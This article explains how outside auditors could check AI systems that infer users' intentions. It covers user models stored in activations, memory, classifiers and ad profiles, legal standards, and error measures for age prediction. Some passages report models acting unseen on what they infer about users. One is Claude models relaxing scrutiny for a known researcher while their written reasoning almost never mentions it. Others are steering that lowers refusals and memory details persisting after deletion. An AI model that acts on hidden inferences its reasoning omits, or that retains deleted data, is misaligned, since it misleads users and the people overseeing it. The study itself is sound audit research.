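# Third-party audits of AI systems that model user intentions

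## What does it mean for an AI system to model a user's intentions?

An AI system models a user's intentions when it infers what the user plans to do from what they type and do, and then acts on that inference. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the school districts around a nearby city compare, and two days later asks what a removal firm charges to empty a three-bedroom house. Although neither message mentions moving, the system concludes that the user plans to move house, and its later replies start to bring up mortgage rates and the best month for children to change schools. Chatbots, phone assistants and advertising systems can all make such inferences. A system's *user model* is everything it has inferred about a particular user, wherever that information is stored.

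The planned move is an *inference*, a conclusion the system draws about the user. It would have been a stated fact if the user had typed "we're moving to Leeds in August". An auditor can check a stated fact against the user's message, but no message confirms the inference. The user may be pricing a move for an elderly parent, writing an article about the cost of moving, or just wondering, and only the user knows which.

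The system may also mistake a desire for an intention. A user may have wanted to move for years without planning to, and an *intention* is a commitment to do something, whereas a *desire* is only wanting something. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that he could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, even knowing he could not do both. It would be irrational to *intend* both, because intentions are parts of plans, and a plan that nobody could carry out does not coordinate anything. Some philosophers think an intention is only a certain combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman rejects this view, and it is hard to explain intention without commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes intention as "not merely predominant desire".

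Auditors can use Bratman's point that a person's intentions, unlike their desires, should be consistent with one another. A user model may be correct if it records that someone wants to live in Leeds and also wants to live in Bristol. If it records that they plan to move their whole household to both cities in August, it almost certainly contains an error, and an auditor can see this without knowing anything else about the user.

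Intentions also differ from preferences and traits. Someone's preference for small schools would shape a move but does not commit them to one. A trait, such as age or being a parent, is not a choice about the future, though systems often infer intentions from traits. Unlike most traits, intentions expire. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, gives the example of a note that a user is going to Singapore in July, which becomes false after July unless it is changed to the past tense. In advertising, "intent" usually means any sign that a person may soon buy something, so the word covers both people who have decided to buy and people who are only tempted.

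### Where a user model can sit

The conclusion that the user is moving could be represented in the language model's activations, saved memory, a separate classifier or an advertising profile. A single *operator* (the company that offers the system to users) may run all four.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a chatbot's activations contain a model of the user. Activations are the numbers a language model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a conversation. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and ran them through LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model whose weights Meta had published. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of the user from the activations. The best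 probes were right on 94 to 98 per cent of the test conversations. The researchers also shifted the activations in a chosen direction to see how the answers changed. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they shifted its activations towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only fragments of the conversations' wording, without a language model, did about as well as the probes. For age, both scored 0.98. The probes may therefore only have picked up how the invented users wrote, so their scores cannot settle whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. The Hawaii answer is separate evidence, and it suggests that something in the activations can shift replies according to how well-off the user appears.

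*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied intentions rather than traits, in the narrow sense of what a person wants from sending a particular message. For example, someone who shares a birdhouse they built may want either recognition or criticism. Kwon kept the final sentences identical and varied only the context before them, such as whether the birdhouse was a birthday present for a mother or a piece for a portfolio. Probes distinguished the two intentions in six open models with 87 to 95 per cent accuracy, even when no word in the message named the wish. A classifier using only the words reached 65 per cent. The models' replies did not always match the inferred intention. Qwen2.5-3B gave unrequested feedback about a third of the time to people who had signalled that they wanted recognition. An inference can therefore be present in a model's activations without being evident in the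 conversation.

*Saved memory* is information about a user that a chatbot keeps from one conversation to the next. OpenAI uses "saved memories" more narrowly, for a list of notes that ChatGPT has been able to write since April 2024, mostly when the user gives a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds its own picture of the user from past chats, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. The 2024 design would probably have recorded nothing about the house-mover, who never asked it to remember anything, but two questions in separate chats may be enough for the newer system to record something.

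A classifier is a separate model with one job, such as estimating a user's age, their risk of harm or how likely they are to buy. Panzer's (2026) *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI began using an age classifier on consumer ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*, its inputs include how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use over time and any age the person has given. Most of these don't depend on the content of any one message. A classifier for buying intent could work the same way and output a score for "likely to move within six months".

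Advertising profiles are the oldest of these stores, and they can be built without a chatbot. An advertising company collects what it can learn about a person (searches, purchases, travel, family status), compares the person with statistically similar people, and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. The profile may belong to a different company from the one that runs the chatbot.

An auditor who inspects one of these places can easily miss what is in the others. Even saved memory, which looks like the easiest to check, is not fully visible to users. ChatGPT shows them a summary, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says it does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. If the user deletes the note about the move and turns memory off, the old chats about schools and removal costs remain, and ChatGPT may recreate the note from them if the user turns memory back on. ChatGPT also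 uses context separately for safety in rare high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a test of five commercial chatbots, found that personal information still leaked after complete deletion.

The same problem arises if the auditor starts from the model instead. A classifier that relies on login times may leave no trace in the language model's activations, so even a perfect reading of them could miss it. Reading the reasoning that many models write before answering is not enough either. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 different users and compared the models' behaviour across them. On average, behaviour changed little, but it changed markedly for some well-known AI researchers. When the user was identified to them as one of these researchers, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, the models treated borderline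 requests with suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often than they did for an ordinary user. Their written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in under 1 per cent of 14,066 trials.

### What operators want intentions for

Operators infer intentions to help users, to sell to them, and to protect them or other people. Knowing about the planned move could serve all three purposes. The chatbot could offer a checklist of whom to notify about the new address, or a removal firm could pay to appear in the conversation. If the user had also written about being afraid of a partner, the plan to leave would be a reason for the system to take extra care.

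The purpose operators talk about most is helping users. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure working. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it recommends a trigger made for the user's camera housing and warns that the trigger won't work with one of the two kinds of flash the user owns. OpenAI chose this example, but it shows why people would want this kind of help.

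An AI system can use much the same inference about a user's intentions to sell things, if someone is willing to pay for it. A removal firm would rather reach one person who is about to move than a thousand who are not, and a chatbot that has been answering a user's questions about schools is well placed to tell whether that user is about to move.

Protection includes age prediction and the refusal of dangerous requests. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account judged likely to belong to someone under 18 moves to a version with extra safeguards, which adults can leave by verifying their age. With refusals, the model may infer the user's intentions without anyone having built a classifier for it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models, that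 tracks whether the user seems to be acting in good faith. When they shifted the activations from "adversarial" towards "benign" without changing a set of harmful requests, the share the model refused fell from 98 to 62 per cent. Shifting the model's estimate of the user's gender had no more effect than a random push of the same size. So a judgement about the person's intentions, separate from the words of the request, accounts for part of the refusals. Holmov and colleagues note that this judgement need not match who the user really is.

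The harm from a wrong guess depends on how the system uses it. Someone who is not moving and gets a tip about removal firms loses a few seconds. An adult misclassified as a teenager loses access to the adult version of the product until they prove their age. When the system uses its guess to sell something, even a correct guess can do harm. A person who is half-decided about moving and gets a persuasive offer at the right moment may end up with an intention that the system helped to create.

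### The "intention economy"

This last possibility is the subject of "Beware the Intention Economy", which Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in December 2024. In the attention economy, websites and social networks compete for people's time and sell it to advertisers. Chaudhary and Penn argue that large language models make possible a further market in signals of what people plan to do. Advertisers can already buy a slot in front of a user now or for next month. In the new market, they could also bid on something the user might do, such as seeing a film, and the assistant would say something like "You mentioned feeling overworked, shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?" It would adapt its wording to the user's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery to raise the chance of a sale.

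The article's evidence, which the University of Cambridge lists in its announcement, is mostly about what companies were saying and building. In 2023, OpenAI called for data expressing human intention, in any language or format. A product director at Shopify, the online shopping platform, spoke the same year of chatbots that would get the user's intent explicitly, and the head of Nvidia talked about using language models to work out what people intend and desire. In 2021, Meta released a dataset for research on human intent. Apple's App Intents, a 2024 toolkit that lets apps work with its assistant Siri, has functions for predicting what a person might do next.

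All of this is good evidence that large companies wanted to infer intentions and were getting the means to do it, but it doesn't show anyone selling inferred intentions. Apple's toolkit, for instance, is meant to let a phone suggest an action to its own user. Chaudhary and Penn themselves called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality" at the time of writing, so their argument is best read as a forecast. Chatbots have since begun to carry advertising, but placing an advertisement next to a conversation is not the same as bidding on the user's inferred intentions. Confirming the forecast would require something like a record of an advertiser paying a price that depended on an inferred intention, and any such records are inside the companies.

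It is also unclear how new this would be. Timothy Taylor, who writes the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025), was only partly persuaded, and pointed out that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described the manipulation of people's wants in 1957. Chaudhary and Penn answer that a conversation, unlike an advertisement, can influence what people "want to want" (a phrase they borrow from the writer James Williams). That is plausible, but showing it would take experiments on real users.

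The phrase "intention economy" originally meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. Doc Searls's 2012 book *The Intention Economy* proposed that customers should announce what they want to buy, so that sellers would not need to guess it through surveillance. On the blog ProjectVRM (2026), he sees AI agents as a way to achieve this, since an agent that works for a person already has information about what that person intends. Stated facts would then replace inferences, which would make an auditor's job much simpler.

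### What a third-party audit is

In a *third-party audit*, a body independent of the company that runs an AI system checks the system against stated criteria and reports whether it meets them. In the house-moving case, a criterion might be that the system must not pass an inferred change of address to advertisers, or that it must not show the inference again to a user who has deleted it.

Companies test their own systems too, sometimes thoroughly. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current over time. These are sensible measures of how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers, but they don't cover whether the user would have wanted it to draw a given conclusion, which an outside body might well have checked first. OpenAI has also reported that ChatGPT's safe responses in conversations involving suicide and self-harm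 improved by 39 per cent on its GPT-5.5 Instant model. It tested this across several chats, using conversations it had designed to emulate high-risk situations. The result may be sound, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

Academic research has the independence an audit needs, but researchers choose their own questions. *FORGETMENOT* has "auditing" in its subtitle and measures leakage with some care. As an audit, it lacks a standard, fixed beforehand, for how much leakage is too much. A university team could carry out an audit if someone set that standard, and most of the methods auditors can use come from academic work.

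How much an auditor can learn depends on access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only use the system and see its outputs. With *grey-box access*, the auditor also sees some internal material, such as logs, settings or intermediate outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activations.

Chen, Holmov, Kwon and their colleagues all had white-box access because they worked on models whose weights anyone can download. Kwon notes that the leading commercial systems do not allow such access. But even full access to a model's weights would not let an auditor examine every place where a system can store a user model. An auditor who could read every activation but had no logs or settings might see the chatbot infer that a user is moving house and still not know whether an advertising profile had recorded it.

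## What would an audit have to check?

An audit of a user model has to trace an inference from the messages that produced it to everything the system does with it. This involves seven checks: inventory, accuracy, visibility, use, influence, sharing and control. The order matters because auditors have to know that the system makes an inference before they can measure its accuracy, and where the inference was kept before they can confirm that it is gone.

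Ruth, an invented user, can serve as the example for all seven checks. In February she asked the chatbot about schools around Leeds and then about removal costs, on behalf of her sister, who has children and is leaving London. The system concluded that Ruth herself plans to move.

### Following one inference through the system

For the *inventory*, the auditor has to find out what the system infers about users, which signals it uses, and where it stores each inference. The operator can supply a list, but the auditor needs something to test it against, such as logs or the behaviour of test accounts. The list for Ruth might show one line in saved memory, "planning a move to Leeds", based on two chats. If the auditor then finds a "likely mover" score in her advertising profile, the system has failed, even if nobody uses the score.

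Such a list can easily omit signals. OpenAI lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources for ChatGPT's memory, so an estate agent's newsletter in Ruth's inbox could have contributed to the conclusion. For age prediction, OpenAI now lists the general topics a person talks about, account history and habits of use, but only as examples of the signals it considers.

An audit would also have to check which details a system stores, not only how many. In *FORGETMENOT*, invented users mentioned 83 kinds of personal detail in ordinary conversation, without asking the chatbots to remember any of them. ChatGPT kept 67 and Claude only 26, but Claude's 26 included every financial detail. The users stated these details outright, so the figures don't cover guesses like the one about Ruth.

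*Accuracy* means how often a conclusion is true of the people the system applies it to, when the system acts on it. To measure it, the auditor compares conclusions with the truth, which for an intention usually means what the user says it is, or the plans the auditor wrote for an invented user. Ruth's entry is false, but one false entry isn't enough to fail a whole system, so the auditor needs a threshold that depends on what the guess is for.

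Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, take the principle that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data from an EU Court of Justice case about a professional examination. The court held that a candidate's wrong answers were not inaccurate personal data, since the purpose of the data was to show what the candidate knew. Häuselmann and Custers would require high accuracy where a mistake can lead to someone being denied a loan or a job. Targeted advertising, they note, only has to be more accurate than untargeted advertising for companies to want it. Suppose one user in fifty is planning a move, and the system picks out a group in which one in five is. The group would be useful to removal firms because it has ten times the share of likely customers, but the system would be wrong about four out of five people in it.

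To check *visibility*, the auditor asks whether users can find out what the system holds about them without already knowing what to look for, since Ruth can't object to a conclusion she has never seen. The auditor compares the inventory with everything the user can see: the memory page, the advertising settings, and the chatbot's answer to "what do you remember about me?" The system fails if it acts on a conclusion that appears in none of these. In the *FORGETMENOT* tests, questions about specific details recovered on average 21 percentage points more of the planted information than the memory pages displayed, and 19 points more than a general question did. For ChatGPT the gaps were 31 and 40 points, while for Claude the specific questions recovered the same share as the memory page displayed. So Ruth could ask what the chatbot remembers about her, hear about her job and her dog, and learn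 nothing about Leeds. Age is easier to look up because OpenAI displays an account's age category in its settings, though only the category.

*Use* concerns the decisions that change because of the inference. The auditor needs to compare the system's behavior with and without the inference, including on requests that seem unrelated to its subject. Ruth would probably forgive the chatbot for offering a checklist of whom to notify about a new address. But if she asks whether to accept a promotion in her present city, the chatbot might dwell on the drawbacks because it has inferred that she is leaving, and she might not notice. The system fails if the inference changes a kind of decision that the operator has not disclosed or has ruled out. If the inference changes nothing, the auditor should report that too, because the operator then has to explain why it keeps the inference.

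Disclosures can be broad enough to cover many practices. OpenAI states in *Ads in ChatGPT* that it selects advertisements partly by the "context and intent" of the current conversation, and that advertisers' bids help decide which one appears first. A removal firm's advertisement under Ruth's second question would fit that description. The decision to show it would also combine bidding with a reading of the user's intent, which is closer to the market Chaudhary and Penn forecast than an advertisement that merely sits beside a chat. OpenAI does not state that the price depends on the intent.

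An audit would have to check for influence, meaning whether the system makes users more likely to do what it predicted of them. Suppose a chatbot infers in February that Ruth plans to buy a house in Leeds, when she has no such plan. It brings up Leeds for months, a mortgage advertisement arrives at a good moment, and by June she is looking at houses there for herself. An auditor who checks accuracy in June will mark the inference as correct. To detect the influence, an auditor needs to know what users intended beforehand, and what a randomly chosen group of similar users went on to intend when the system did not act on its guesses about them.

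Failure is harder to define here than in any other check, because truthful information can change a user's plans too. Ruth may be glad to learn from an assistant that she could afford a bigger house in Leeds. One workable criterion is that a system fails if it moves users towards something an advertiser pays for, and moves them further than plain information on the same subject would. People who haven't made up their minds are the most open to this, and they are also attractive to advertisers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that people often use ChatGPT when "working toward a decision", and that advertisements can help them then.

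To check *sharing*, the auditor has to establish who outside the system receives the inference or could work it out from what they receive. The evidence is a record of what leaves the system, and any recipient the operator has not disclosed is a failure. If a removal firm asks to advertise to people who are about to move, and Ruth clicks on its advertisement, the firm can tell from her visit to its website that the system probably classed her as someone about to move. This could happen even if OpenAI's assurance that advertisers get only aggregated figures is literally true. OpenAI also promises guardrails against narrow targeting, and an auditor would want to know how narrow a group an advertiser can reach.

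Remembered details can also leave the system through tools. ChatGPT may use them to word a web search, according to OpenAI, so Ruth's request for "flats to rent" could go out as "flats to rent in Leeds". *FORGETMENOT* also tested Gemini, Google's assistant, when it could send email on an invented user's behalf. Of the 83 kinds of detail, 59, including home addresses, reached an outside recipient at least once, although they had not come up in the conversations that led to the emails. The equivalent for Ruth would be an email to her manager about holiday dates that mentions her relocation.

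Once Ruth finds the entry, she can correct it, delete it or opt out of personalisation. To test *control*, the auditor does each of these and then repeats the earlier checks. The system fails if the conclusion survives anywhere on the inventory, comes back, or still changes decisions after the operator's own deadline. Talking to the chatbot isn't enough, because ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a subject without deleting the source. A chatbot that has stopped talking about Leeds may still have the information. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, so an auditor who looks on the second day can't tell whether a deletion has failed or is still in progress. *FORGETMENOT* tested chatbots after deleting everything it could. Direct questions still drew planted details out of ChatGPT 26.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent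 for Claude and never for Gemini. The details that Microsoft's Copilot revealed after deletion included a relocation.

Correction raises a difficulty that deletion doesn't. Häuselmann and Custers point out that under EU law, a person who wants a company to correct data must supply objectively verifiable evidence of the accurate version. Ruth could do this for her date of birth, but she has no document to prove that she isn't planning to move. An operator that took her word for it would be doing more than the law seems to require.

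### Four standards to judge by

An auditor needs a standard to decide whether a system passes any of these checks. The four candidates are the operator's published policy, the law, what users agreed to or expect, and whether the inference is justified at all.

A published policy is the easiest standard to apply, because the operator wrote it and can hardly call it unreasonable. But the operator can also rewrite it, and an operator that promises little will pass easily. The operator cannot rewrite the law, but the law covers inferences unevenly. Custers and Vrabec (2024) conclude in *Tell me something new* that under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, people's right to have data erased extends to inferred data, their right to have it corrected does not, and their right to see it applies only in part. On their reading, the right to erasure does not cover the categories in which a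 company places people, so if Ruth lived in the EU, she could have the note about Leeds deleted but could still be labelled a "likely mover".

By checking a system against users' expectations, an auditor can catch conduct that a policy permits. The auditor has to ask users what they expect, preferably before they get used to the practice. Their agreement to the terms is a weak substitute, since people agree to terms they haven't read in order to use the service.

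A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the content and advertisements they see on its apps. Suppose Ruth had asked Meta AI her questions and then seen advertisements for removal firms on Instagram. The system would pass by Meta's policy, because it did what Meta had announced, but it may well fail by Ruth's expectations, because she asked an assistant for a price and got advertisements in a different app. Nusca (2025), in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, reported that users would not be able to opt out, so her continued use of Instagram is poor evidence that she agreed.

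### The right to reasonable inferences

The hardest standard to apply is whether an inference should be drawn at all. The legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt worked it out in detail in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law gives people some control over the data that goes into a system but very little over the conclusions that come out, which makes inferences "economy class" personal data. They traced this to the Court of Justice, which has held that data protection law is not meant to ensure that decisions about people are accurate. They did not think users' expectations filled the gap, since a practice can become normal without becoming acceptable.

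"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that a company should have to justify a high-risk inference before using it at scale. The company would explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. It could still do exploratory work beforehand to find out whether the inference is any good. Once the inference was in use, a person could contest it by objecting and supplying further information, but the company could keep its view.

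An inference is high-risk in their scheme if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or probably will. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify and contributes to an important decision. "Plans to move house" may or may not be high-risk. It is probably harmless when used to advertise cardboard boxes. But if removal firms quoted higher prices to people whom the system judged to be committed to a date, the inference would be hard to verify and would cost people money. EU regulators have given differential pricing as an example of a significant effect. If Ruth were leaving a violent partner, the inference would invade her privacy however it was used.

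German law has imposed similar requirements on credit scoring. Rules in place from 2010, and no longer in force, required companies to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data. They barred predictions based on a person's address alone, and required companies to tell people when an address played a part. Credit predictions are easier to check than predictions of intentions, though, because lenders' records eventually show whether a borrower repaid or defaulted. No comparable record exists of the plans people did or didn't have.

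Some philosophers would say there is nothing to justify. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the principle that someone who obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Ruth typed her questions freely, and a friend who saw them might have guessed the same thing. The principle is plausible for the guess itself, but it doesn't settle what the company may do with that guess. The company would still have to justify charging her more for a removal. And if it received her questions in order to answer them, it may not have obtained them legitimately for advertising.

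Companies also object on grounds of secrecy. Custers and Vrabec note that profiles and the tools that produce them often give a firm its competitive edge, and that firms may argue that disclosing a profile would let others reverse-engineer their methods. This objection is strongest against explaining everything to every user. A third-party auditor under a duty of confidentiality could examine the justification without publishing it.

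The more serious problem for an auditor is that nobody has set the pass marks. In a summary published by the Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that standards for acceptable inferences still need work, including minimum thresholds for testing whether a method is reliable. So two auditors could apply Wachter and Mittelstadt's three justifications to Ruth's case in good faith and reach opposite verdicts.

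The right is still only a proposal in the EU, where recent debate has been about whether to keep existing protections. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, included a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same record could be personal data for one company and not for another. The GDPR might then not have covered a "likely mover" label attached to a number if the firm holding it couldn't link the number to a name. That change was dropped after a joint opinion from the EU's data protection authorities, according to *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of several changes in a first compromise between governments, but warned that others could still weaken safeguards. An auditor can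 still use Wachter and Mittelstadt's three justifications as criteria, though operators have no legal duty to supply all three.

### Promises specific enough to test

An auditor could already use operators' published promises as criteria, and some of them are precise. OpenAI states in its *Temporary Chat FAQ* that temporary chats create no memories. Google tells users in its Gemini privacy notice that their chats "are not being used to show you ads", wording that appears in both versions of the notice that ConductAtlas compared. Each promise below is listed with a finding that would show it had been broken.

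| Subject | Operator | Promise | Finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | OpenAI | Temporary chats create no memories | A detail given only in a temporary chat comes up in a later ordinary one |
| Memory | OpenAI | If a user turns off reference to chat history, what ChatGPT remembered from past chats is due for deletion within 30 days | That information is still in OpenAI's systems on day 31 |
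| Advertising | OpenAI | Advertisements do not influence answers | Answers favour advertisers more often in accounts that get advertisements than in matched accounts that don't |
| Advertising | OpenAI | No advertisements near personal health, mental health or politics | A sponsored product under a reply about depression |
| Advertising | Meta | Chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp don't affect other Meta apps unless the user has linked the accounts | Instagram advertisements change after a chat on an unlinked WhatsApp account |
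| Advertising | Google | Gemini chats are not used for advertisements | Advertisements on other Google services follow a subject raised only in Gemini |
| Age | OpenAI | No age prediction after a user has verified their age | The classifier's logs contain a new score for a verified adult |
| Age | OpenAI | No advertisements in accounts that ChatGPT treats as under 18 | An advertisement appears in such an account |

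Even a precise promise can leave some cases unclear. Meta has said it will not use conversations on certain sensitive topics to target advertisements. PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December* lists these topics, including health, religion and trade union membership. If Ruth told Meta AI that she was moving to be near a hospital where she was having treatment, the conversation would be about health, but the intention to move would not. The promise doesn't make clear whether Meta could then show her an advertisement for a removal firm.

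An auditor also has to decide which version of a company's promise to test. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI's longer help page on memory also includes details that ChatGPT saves on its own as useful context. *FORGETMENOT* cites earlier research which found that users had not initiated 96 per cent of the entries in ChatGPT's memory. If that still holds, ChatGPT would fail an audit based on the first description but pass one based on the second.

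Other promises cannot be tested as written. One of OpenAI's advertising principles, "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue", would be compatible with almost anything an auditor found. To make it testable, OpenAI would have to name a measure of trust and say how far that measure could fall before the company withdrew an advertising format. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its advertising pilot had not affected "consumer trust metrics", but it did not say what the metrics were.

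## Are the system's guesses about users correct?

No document can confirm what someone intends the way a passport confirms their age. What the person does later may not settle it either. Suppose the system concludes that a user plans to move to Leeds, and a year later the user hasn't moved. The system may have been wrong, but the user may also have dropped the plan or still be waiting to sell their home. An outsider can't tell these cases apart.

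### What to compare a guess with

Auditors can't observe a user's intentions, so they need a proxy. They can ask the user, look at what the user does later, have other people judge from the conversation, or invent a user whose intentions they specify.

Asking users is the obvious choice, and one question would have cleared up Ruth's case. Her answer would only hold for the moment she gave it, though. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on why people fail to do what they intend, describes a study in which about half of the variation in intentions to exercise came from changes within the same person over time, and another in which the figure was 71 per cent. Plans to move house are presumably steadier, but an auditor who asks in June about a conclusion from February is asking people to remember what they intended, after months in which the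 system may have acted on its guess. Some people will also hide the plans that matter most, such as leaving a partner, and asking about a plan can give someone the idea.

Later behaviour is a poor guide to what someone intended, although it is easier to observe. By one estimate that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 46 per cent of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. So if a system correctly identified 100 people who intended to exercise, an auditor who judged it by their later behaviour might mark 46 of its guesses as wrong. Some people also exercise without having intended to, and the auditor would give the system credit for wrongly ascribing the intention to them.

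Other reviews measure the gap between intentions and behaviour by the share of variation in behaviour that intentions explain. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, from 2022, gives 18 to 23 per cent across a broad range of behaviours. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a 2025 analysis that pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants, gives 28 per cent for exercise (a correlation of about 0.53). These figures describe groups, and Jekauc and colleagues warn against applying them to individuals. Most of the research also concerns health, and someone who has signed a lease is probably more likely to follow through than someone who has resolved to jog.

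Part of the gap comes from careless measurement. Researchers may ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, and then ask how many minutes they exercised last week. Jekauc and colleagues want the intention and the behaviour to match in target, action, context and time, and auditors could ask the same of operators. A user model's entry "plans to move her own household to Leeds by the end of August" can be proved wrong, whereas "plans to move" hardly can, because the user might always move later. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, from 2016, also found that intentions predict behaviour better over shorter intervals. That helps an auditor check a plan to see a film on Friday, but it is not much use for a move in August, where there may be little to observe until the move happens.

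An auditor can also ask annotators to read the conversation and record what they think the user intended. This works on old conversations and doesn't disturb anyone. But annotators see the same words as the system and can make the same mistake. Ten people who read Ruth's questions about schools and removal costs might all conclude that she was moving, and their agreement wouldn't prove that she was.

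Testing with invented users removes that doubt. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten of them to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Three language models took turns playing the users in 90 conversations with three chatbots, and clinicians rated the results. Using several models is a sensible precaution, because a chatbot's score might otherwise depend on how one model writes. But Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Simulations* that language models tend to play users who are too agreeable. Real users in distress can be vague, and some use private codes. Invented users also can't show how common a plan or a risk is among real users, because the auditor decides how many to invent.

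### Measures of error

How common something is turns out to matter a great deal. Take a classifier that sorts accounts into those of minors and those of adults, and suppose that 5 per cent of accounts belong to minors. The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for minors and 90 per cent of the time for adults. These numbers are invented, but they show why "90 per cent accurate" can be a misleading description. For 100,000 accounts, the results are:

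| | Minors | Adults | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as minors | 4,500 | 9,500 | 14,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 85,500 | 86,000 |
| All accounts | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of minors that the classifier flags, here 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of adults that it does not flag, which is also 90 per cent. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors. That is 4,500 out of 14,000, or about 32 per cent, so roughly two out of three flagged accounts belong to adults. Because there are 19 times as many adults as minors, the 10 per cent error rate among adults produces more flags than the 90 per cent success rate among minors.

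The same calculation works for any classifier, if the auditor knows the base rate, which is the share of people for whom the guess would be true:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If 20 per cent of accounts belonged to minors, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 69 per cent. At the original 5 per cent, raising the sensitivity to 99 per cent would make only about 34 per cent of flags correct, while raising the specificity to 99 per cent would make 83 per cent correct. An operator that wants to flag fewer adults by mistake should therefore work on specificity. Overall accuracy does not show this, because a classifier that never flagged anyone would still classify 95 per cent of accounts correctly.

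Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then also needs to check *calibration*, which is whether the scores match how often the guesses are true. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 accounts a 70 per cent chance of belonging to a minor, about 700 of them do. A system that gave every account a score of 5 per cent would be perfectly calibrated in the example above, but useless. A system can also be calibrated on average but not for particular groups, if it scores one group too high and another too low.

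Calibration is hard to check for intentions because it is unclear what to compare the score with. Suppose the system gives a user a 30 per cent chance of moving within six months. An auditor can count how many people with that score moved. This would show whether the system is good at predicting moves, but not how many of those people were planning to move when it made its guess, although an operator might well describe the score as "intent".

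### ChatGPT's age prediction

Age prediction avoids this problem, because every account holder has an age. OpenAI says on its help page that the prediction "is not perfect", but gives no error rates there. *Our approach to age prediction* says that running the system helps OpenAI learn which signals improve accuracy, so the company presumably measures accuracy. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change later, so an adult's account may move to the teen version after months of normal use.

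In March 2026, The Decoder summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, which implies a sensitivity of about 88 per cent. About 100 million under-18s reportedly use ChatGPT each week, so potentially 12 million minors have adult accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many of the users flagged as minors are adults without knowing the system's specificity, the share of adults it correctly classes as adults. If ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, roughly 900 million are adults. At a specificity of 90 per cent, the system would flag 90 million adults along with 88 million minors, and about half of its flags would be wrong. At 99 per cent, it would flag 9 million adults, and about nine flags in ten would be right.

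TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had wrongly put some adults in teen mode and that they resented having to give up private information to get out. They appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. It asks for a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country, and may ask for both in Italy. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only the result and age-related information such as a date of birth.

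These appeals are a poor basis for estimating the error rate because they reveal only adults wrongly placed in teen mode. A 15-year-old with an adult account has good reason not to report the mistake. Appeals also undercount misclassified adults, since some won't bother to appeal and others won't hand over a selfie. A better method would be to draw accounts at random, both flagged and unflagged, and ask their holders for proof of age. Teenagers who lied at sign-up would probably be the least willing to take part, so the auditor would also have to report how many people refused.

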